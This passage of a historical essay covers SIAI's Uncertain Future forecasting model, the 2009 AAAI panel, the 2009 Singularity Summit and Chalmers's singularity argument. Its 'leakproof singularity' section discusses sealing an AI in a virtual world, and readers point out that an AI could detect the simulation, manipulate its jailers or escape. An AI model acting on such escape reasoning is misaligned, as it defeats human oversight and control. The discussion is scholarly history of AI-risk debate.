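The answer depends heavily on how much of the brain the simulation has to copy. One button on the site set the required computing power at about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. That setting lowers the hardware probability to 0.46 and the product to 0.14. Kurzweil's lower figure makes the hardware almost certain and raises the product to 0.31.

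The start date also causes a problem, because the user's curve for brain knowledge puts about 9% of its probability before 2010, when nobody yet had the knowledge. SIAI's *A6 Math*, which covers the second kind of AI, gives a formula that counts only the probability from 2010 onward and does not scale it up to make up for the loss. If the software treats brain knowledge the same way, the 0.35 becomes 0.26 and the product becomes about 0.21.

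### Adding the second kind of AI

The model does not divide non-neuromorphic AI into hardware and knowledge. The user draws one lognormal curve for its arrival, and the model combines the two kinds by adding their probabilities and subtracting their product, so as not to count twice the cases in which both arrive. If the user gives non-neuromorphic AI a 20% chance by 2030, the probability of AI of some kind is

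0.28 + 0.20 − 0.28 × 0.20 ≈ 0.42

According to *A6 Math*, the model uses the 20% as entered. It does not multiply it by the 90% chance that AI is possible at all, even though the site's first question covered every kind of non-biological AI. The question on computing power came with a note to assume that neuromorphic AI was possible, because the model would account for users' doubts later. The question on non-neuromorphic AI had no such note. A user who made the same assumption there, and meant 20% if AI is possible, should get 0.40 instead of 0.42.

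That difference is small, but it would be large for a sceptic. Someone who chose Searle's 5% and then entered 20% for non-neuromorphic AI would get at least a 20% chance of building something they thought had only a 5% chance of being possible. The tool was meant to expose such contradictions.

### Disasters and faster research

The model then departs from business as usual by allowing for a nuclear war or another disaster that badly sets back science. The user enters an annual rate for 2010 and another for 2070, with a range of uncertainty around each. SIAI's *A8 Math* describes an additional variable, the world's "disaster-proneness", which stays constant throughout the period, so if the world is more prone to nuclear war than the user expected in 2010, it remains so in 2070.

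One of the site's buttons used an estimate by Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor, of a 1% chance of nuclear war a year, and SIAI put a range of about 0.2% to 5% around it. At a constant annual rate R, the probability of at least one war in n years is 1 − e^(−nR). Over 60 years this comes to 45% at Hellman's rate, 11% at the low end and 95% at the high end. The model averages over the possible rates but holds each one constant over time, so a dangerous decade is not offset by a safe one.

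Next, the model allows for the possibility that people will become better at research. The method it covers in most detail is iterated embryo selection, which nobody had yet done in humans. Scientists would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, fertilise the eggs, read the embryos' DNA and choose those with the genes they wanted. They would then make new eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos and start again. Each round would produce a new generation without the wait for a child to grow up.

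The model measures the effect in "research years", which SIAI defined in *A9 Math*. It starts with 100,000 researchers. The research years done in one calendar year are

(100,000 + the contribution of embryo-selected researchers) ÷ 100,000 × the effect of other enhancements

Suppose 1,000 future researchers are conceived in one year through embryo selection, and each will do the work of ten ordinary ones. Once they turn 20, they add the equivalent of 10,000 ordinary researchers, and research speeds up by a tenth. The model starts in 2010 and counts nobody under 20, so embryo selection could not affect the result for 2030. Other enhancements, such as drugs, could help sooner. If they gradually doubled everyone's output by 2070, the 20 years to 2030 would contain about 22.5 years of research at the original pace. The probability for 2030 would then be the same as the original curve's probability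 for the middle of 2032.

SIAI assumed that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years. This is generous to the larger group, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Finally, the model combines AI with disaster. *A10 Math* gives the formula:

P(disruption) = P(disaster) + P(AI) − P(disaster) × P(AI)

If the user from the example ignores enhancement and puts the chance of a disaster by 2030 at 10%, the chance that business as usual ends by 2030 is 0.10 + 0.42 − 0.042, or about 0.48. The chance that it lasts until 2030 is then 52%.

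SIAI's pages describe one of the inputs inconsistently. In The Uncertain Future's *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, SIAI wrote that the final AI curve also took into account catastrophes that might stop research, while *A9 Math* mentions only faster research. The disruption formula requires the probability of AI in a world without disasters, so it would give too low a figure if the AI curve already allowed for them.

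### Independence and anchoring

The model treats almost all of the user's uncertainties as independent, though SIAI admitted in its answers to users that they are not. For example, a brain simulation that has to copy every neuron needs both more computing power and better brain scans than one that can use a coarser copy. A user might also be too optimistic about technology in general, which would skew several estimates at once.

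Correlations like these make both very early and very late AI more likely. Suppose enough hardware and enough brain knowledge each have a 10% chance of arriving by some early date. The chance of both is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always arrive together. Suppose also that each kind of AI has a 30% chance of not arriving by 2070. The chance that neither arrives is 9% if they are independent and 30% if they succeed or fail together. SIAI had set out to correct people's overconfidence in their favourite stories, but assuming independence makes the result too confident for a user whose answers are correlated.

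The model also assumes that enhancement speeds up AI research but doesn't change the risk of disaster, though better biologists could make more dangerous germs or better vaccines. SIAI listed this assumption among the model's possible inaccuracies, along with the assumption that enhanced researchers don't speed up enhancement itself.

The site's sample answers may also have distorted the results. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay too close to it, an effect called anchoring. SIAI warned users that if they started from its default values, they would probably adjust them too little. But it also offered buttons that loaded its interpretations of other people's views, and some of these were loose. The neurobiologist Steven Rose rejected the idea that a computer could encode the brain's software. SIAI took this to mean that nobody would ever get the software right,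 yet his button loaded a curve with a median of 2266. SIAI criticised Kurzweil for leaving out probabilities, but it supplied them itself for his button, which gave a two-thirds chance to the years from 2022 to 2037.

In the LessWrong thread *The Uncertain Future*, a reader posted results from ranges mostly set wide enough to cover all the experts' suggested values, so the width of those ranges depended on which experts were chosen. The results gave a 70% chance of neuromorphic AI by 2070, a 90% chance of AI of some kind by then, and a 48% chance of a disaster. Under the model's formulas, the first two figures imply about a 67% chance of non-neuromorphic AI, and the last two imply a 95% chance of disruption.

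The reader did not "deeply endorse" these numbers. The tool treated 2070 as the end of time and had no question about energy supplies. It also couldn't represent the reader's suspicion that parents choosing their children's genes might produce shallower people and less research. A small nuclear exchange might even speed up AI by frightening governments into spending more on military research. The reader noticed that disasters dominated the early decades and AI the later ones, and wondered whether the best policy was to prevent disasters while delaying AI. Another user thought this was the right way to read the results. But the model doesn't estimate what any policy would achieve, and its AI and disaster curves do not affect each other, so it can't support that conclusion by itself.

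### What became of the tool

Rayhawk and colleagues called the tool an early trial. They hoped to turn it into a platform where forecasters could add new parts to a shared model and fit them to historical data, and SIAI wrote a grant proposal to improve the tool. It was a Java applet, a program that ran inside a web page, and one LessWrong reader gave up after the boxes kept returning to their old values. Another wrote in 2013 that Java in the browser was "effectively dead" and asked for a version without it. A later copy of the opening page, MIRI's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, has the institute's new name but still has instructions to install Java 6.

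The code appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 27 April 2012. As of its last check in January 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed no changes to the code after 29 April 2012.

By the end of 2012 the institute was giving simpler advice. It had collected past predictions about AI, and Stuart Armstrong presented a study of them at that year's Summit. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) concluded that people should widen their ranges and plan for uncertainty, since nobody could confidently call human-level AI either near or far off. The Uncertain Future had also included advice to widen ranges, but it produced a curve precise enough for users to read off a percentage for each year.

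### Neural networks and a later forecast

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained on large amounts of data, and they fit neither of the tool's descriptions well. Nobody builds them by copying a human brain in detail, so the tool's rules would class them as non-neuromorphic, a group that also included designs based on the brain only in broad outline. But SIAI expected a theory of intelligence to guide non-neuromorphic designs, whereas developers train a network and then study what it has learned. In this respect the networks resemble SIAI's neuromorphic AI, whose makers would not need to understand all its workings.

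The mismatch affects the forecast as well as the labels. Training a large network takes enormous amounts of computing, and companies have rapidly increased their spending on it. The Uncertain Future modelled computing and funding only for brain simulation, and held funding constant. It relied on a single curve drawn by the user for the kind of AI that people went on to build. Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell, argued in 2016 that over long periods it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it.

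The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also defines its milestones by what AI can do. In its scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), AI surpasses the best human programmers in 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The scenario is a single story of the kind SIAI objected to, but the group published probability estimates alongside it. Its forecasts include an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research.

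The Uncertain Future doesn't account for that speed-up. Its model assumes that only people do research until human-level AI arrives, so the only way to speed up research is to improve the researchers. The model could have included AI assistance without new mathematics by using its "research years". If AI tools doubled what researchers achieved, each calendar year would count as two research years. This gain could begin immediately, without a 20-year wait for children to grow up.

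## The AAAI panel and the New York Summit

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, convened a panel of 25 leading researchers on the long-term effects of their work. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its members included Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, both prominent in machine learning, and Sebastian Thrun, whose team had built Stanley, the driverless car that won a desert race in 2005. AAAI lists nobody from SIAI among the members, although the panel's terms of reference cited Good's intelligence explosion and asked members to consider whether people might lose control of intelligent machines.

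The panel split into three groups, which covered long-term concerns about pace and control, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of email and phone calls, members met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, on 21 and 22 February 2009. In August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term concerns suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

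The chairs' report contains little of that explanation. The closest it comes is a comparison with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. The biologists' problem was urgent because their methods were advancing fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress disappointing. Disappointing progress is a reason to expect human-level AI late, but it has no bearing on what would happen once machines could design better machines.

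The panel still wanted more research. Members agreed that methods for verifying how complex systems will behave would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The panel's second group warned that future malware might learn about its victims and act on what it learned. LessWrong's readers seem to have missed all this until May 2010, when one of them posted the chairs' conclusions and said he could find nothing published to justify them.

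About five years after the panel, Selman recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that members had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. He thought many AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Neural networks accounted for much of this progress, which he admitted the field had not predicted. He now recommended "Friendly AI by design", including provable limits on what a system can do.

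Horvitz wanted a permanent version of the panel. In 2014 Stanford University accepted his proposal for a century-long study, with a new group of experts reporting every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) included loss of control among the study's topics and asked what research might make it less likely. He still expected the harm from delays in using AI to outweigh the dangers that some people feared.

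### The Summit leaves California

None of the panel's members spoke at the Singularity Summit, which took place on 3 and 4 October 2009 at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan. The first three Summits had been in the San Francisco Bay Area. Vassar, who organised the event as SIAI's president, said in KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) that New York would open the Summit to the East Coast and Europe. He also wanted a wider range of subjects, from consciousness to forecasting methods. Yudkowsky (2009) told LessWrong readers in *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* that the organisers were "really trying to raise the intellectual level this year".

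Forbes reported that more than 800 people attended the summit, and Ronald Bailey of Reason magazine put the number at about 900 in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009). With 800 attendees, SIAI's conference income of $194,686 averages about $240 each, about half the $498 ticket price, so many attendees must have used the student, early booking or referral discounts, or paid nothing.

The programme had about 30 talks and panels. *Singularity Summit 2009*, Andy Ross's collection of the programme and extracts from reviews, lists speakers including SIAI staff, AI researchers, neuroscientists, a chemist who built structures out of DNA, two economists and the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey. Some of the AI researchers were far more optimistic than the AAAI panel. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee argued that general AI might be about ten years away, then asked for a show of hands.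 Most of the audience disagreed, according to Khan.

### Dangers, biases and ideal agents

Salamon gave the opening talk, on shaping the intelligence explosion. She argued that AI more capable than people was inevitable and dangerous. If its goals differed from ours, it would compete with us for the resources it needed to achieve them. Nobody could control an intelligence explosion once it had started, so designers had to build in the right goals from the beginning.

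Stephen Wolfram, who created the mathematical software Mathematica, was less worried. He expected AI to come from searching the space of all possible programs for useful ones. According to Stuart Fox's report for Popular Science, Wolfram thought such an AI would be safe because it would exist only to find new knowledge, and killing people would not help it do that. But by Salamon's argument, killing people might help, because a machine whose only goal was knowledge could always use more computers and more energy, and people would be using some of the same materials.

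Kurzweil, the Summit's most popular speaker, also disagreed with SIAI about how to make AI safe. He began his talk on critics of the Singularity with things computers now did that people had once said they never could. He said each achievement stops seeming impressive as soon as people understand how it works. He then gave three objections to the proposal that scientists should give up the most dangerous technologies: the world would lose their benefits, only a totalitarian government could enforce a ban, and the work would continue underground. According to Ari Schulman (2009), who covered the event for The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, Kurzweil thought the best way to give future AI good values was for people to hold those values now.

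SIAI considered that far from enough. Yudkowsky argued for Friendly AI on the grounds that a machine does not automatically acquire its makers' values, so someone has to work out how to build them in. Schulman complained that Kurzweil answered common misconceptions but avoided his strongest critics.

Yudkowsky spoke on the second day about why people neglect the risk of extinction. People think homicide kills more people than stomach cancer, though it kills fewer. They have trouble feeling the difference between large numbers, judge a danger by how easily they can remember an example, and hold back when nobody else in a crowd is acting. He expected all these errors to be at their worst with extinction, because nobody remembers a human extinction and the numbers are as large as they could be. He ended by calling it crazy that Americans spend millions on football and so little on addressing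 threats to the species.

Schulman found Yudkowsky condescending. He thought politics had to settle disagreements about which threats matter, because they involve values. He also asked what was wrong with football, since a society that spent everything on survival would forget what it lived for. But Yudkowsky's comparison supports only moving some of the money, and people can be wrong about causes of death whatever their values. Schulman was more convincing when he said that a list of biases gives far too simple a picture of how people and societies decide. Such a list also cannot show that any particular danger is real.

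Salamon tried to put a number on the danger in the Summit's last talk, a back-of-the-envelope calculation of how much it matters to know what matters. She thought people mostly act out of habit or to fill a role, and would achieve more if they wrote down rough estimates first. Her own estimate gave AI a 7% risk and counted about 7 billion lives at stake. If, as Schulman supposed, she meant a 7% chance that everyone would die, the expected loss is

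0.07 × 7 billion = 490 million lives

Research that removed even a thousandth of that risk would save 490,000 lives on average. She concluded that people should think "damn hard" about the subject and fund research on it, including SIAI's. Schulman found the figures silly and the ending an anticlimax. A 7% risk is too large for the argument to be a case of Pascal's Mugging, but its weak step is inferring the good a donation would do from the size of the risk. Karnofsky pressed SIAI on that point the following year.

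Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, took a mathematical approach. He had defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that considers every computable world consistent with its observations. It gives each world a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the program that describes it, so simpler worlds count for more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across these worlds. AIXI can't be built because it would need unlimited computing power, but it gives a precise meaning to "as intelligent as possible".

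Hutter suggested using such definitions to ask what a very advanced agent would want, including whether it would take drugs, reproduce, kill itself or improve itself. He also said that AIXI implies an upper limit on intelligence, which might be lower than what people imagine when they talk of a singularity. Schulman doubted that anyone could learn this much from the formalism. Knowing that a limit exists does not tell us how far above human intelligence it is, and that distance matters a great deal to the argument David Chalmers had presented earlier that day.

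### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, came to the Summit as an outsider. Schulman thought his talk was "far and away" the best of the first day. Chalmers turned Good's short paragraph about the intelligence explosion into a series of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false, which the AAAI panel had not done.

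The fullest version is in Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. There "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
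3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also has an exception for what Chalmers called defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Fox noticed one possible defeater at the Summit: the first AI to surpass us might see that building something cleverer than itself was a bad idea.

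Chalmers gave two main arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. Philosophers such as Searle would answer that a simulated brain might not really think. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it had a mind. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over half.

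The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are "extendible", meaning that improving them produces a more intelligent system. A learning program or simulated evolution would probably qualify. Copying a human brain does not, because a more accurate copy is still only as intelligent as a human. Chalmers replied that such copies, running on fast computers, could help researchers find an extendible method. An attendee objected in a blog post, *David Chalmers* (2009), that human-level intelligence might be all that is possible. Chalmers allowed for this in the paper, but saw little reason to think that humans happened to be at the limit.

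He considered the third premise the most vulnerable. It needs what he called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations the latest system is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first, and 100 times the human level is one threshold that Chalmers suggested for superintelligence. But suppose that the gains halve, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The improvements then go on for ever and hardly add up to anything:

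1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

The series never rises more than about 21% above its starting value. The dispute between believers in an explosion and sceptics can be reduced to which of these two patterns is closer to the truth, and in 2009 no machine designers of the right kind existed to measure. Chalmers made the thesis easier to accept by requiring it to hold only for one type of system and for enough steps to reach superintelligence.

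It is also unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers conceded that for any scale on which the argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore restated the argument without referring to intelligence. The new version requires an ability, such as programming skill, that helps a system create others with more of the same ability. It also requires a second ability that people care about and that tends to rise with the first. He thought scientific skill might rise this way but was less sure about wisdom or happiness.

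### The leakproof singularity

At the Summit, Chalmers also proposed a way to keep the process under control. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, reported that Chalmers compared four routes to AI and thought simulated evolution the most likely to succeed. Programs would compete inside a virtual world, and people would watch them and select the cleverest. To make the world "leakproof", its builders would let in no information from outside, not even the fact that an outside existed. An AI that knew nothing about people could not manipulate them into releasing it. If all went well, people could later join the superintelligences by uploading, replacing their neurons with digital equivalents one at a time while awake.

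Wood's readers criticized the plan. One called it repugnant to cage an intelligent being and said the prisoners would be unlikely to think well of their jailers. Another pointed out that a perfectly sealed world would be useless because its makers would get nothing out of it. A third, gwern, noted that growing an AI would take constant adjustment from outside, and that ordinary software can often detect when it is running on a simulated computer. By the time Chalmers published the paper, he had largely come to agree with them, and wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world almost certainly would.

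Chalmers credited the invitation to the Summit with spurring him to think more about the subject. He tried out the argument at several universities, including Oxford in May 2010, and thanked Vassar and Shulman for comments on the paper, which came out that year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal then ran 26 responses. In one of them, *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) called the paper the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. Hanson, who had also written a response, summarised Hutter's position in *Hutter on Singularity*. Hutter was not sure that anything could be much more intelligent than a human, rather than just think faster. Chalmers (2012) replied to the responses in *The singularity* and kept his conclusion. SIAI had spent years trying to interest academics in the intelligence explosion, and Chalmers's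 guest talk did more to interest them than SIAI's own 2009 conference papers.

### Reviews

Reviewers disagreed about whether the Summit had worked as an event. David Orban, writing for Singularity Hub, called it "a resounding success". He was hardly neutral, since he was recording interviews with the speakers at Vassar's invitation, as he had mentioned in *Singularity Summit 09 coming up in New York* (2009).

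Schulman praised the organisation and little else. Most talks on the first day struck him as dry, too short for their technical detail and only loosely connected to the Singularity. Kurzweil ran 20 minutes over time with unprepared remarks on the other speakers, and on the second day repeated much of his book. The final panel discussed personalities. In his closing piece, which *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) reprints, Schulman complained of celebrity worship and said that many attendees wanted more chance to question the speakers. He thought the organisers had used the format of an academic conference for a movement. Many attendees had known the movement only through the internet, and he thought they had come more to talk about their common cause than to hear facts.

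Khan's account supports him on this. Khan liked several of the talks, but he went mainly to socialise, noticed that many others were always in the coffee room, and valued the people he met in bars more than anything he heard on stage. Such socialising was a considerable benefit to an institute that recruited through personal contact. It did less to raise the intellectual level, as Yudkowsky had hoped, or to impress clever people who were new to these ideas, the aim one LessWrong reader had ranked first.

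*Machine Intelligence* (Myers 2009), the Forbes report, suggests that the idea of the Singularity had some success with investors and none with computer scientists. Two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they thought the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments. But Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who had not attended, said that none of his colleagues there or elsewhere had ever mentioned the Singularity. One student is weak evidence about a whole field, but the senior researchers on the AAAI panel had given much the same impression.

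### The sale

SIAI ran the Summit for three more years. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University, a California company that Kurzweil had co-founded to teach business and government leaders about new technology. The university also acquired the Singularity Institute's name and web address, and planned to expand the Summit to cover its own teaching subjects, including energy, medicine and entrepreneurship (Singularity University, 2012). The institute agreed to change its name and help produce some of the later Summits.

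Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, told supporters that 12 years of building a movement had produced enough supporters and potential researchers for the institute to concentrate on research. The institute announced that month that most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".
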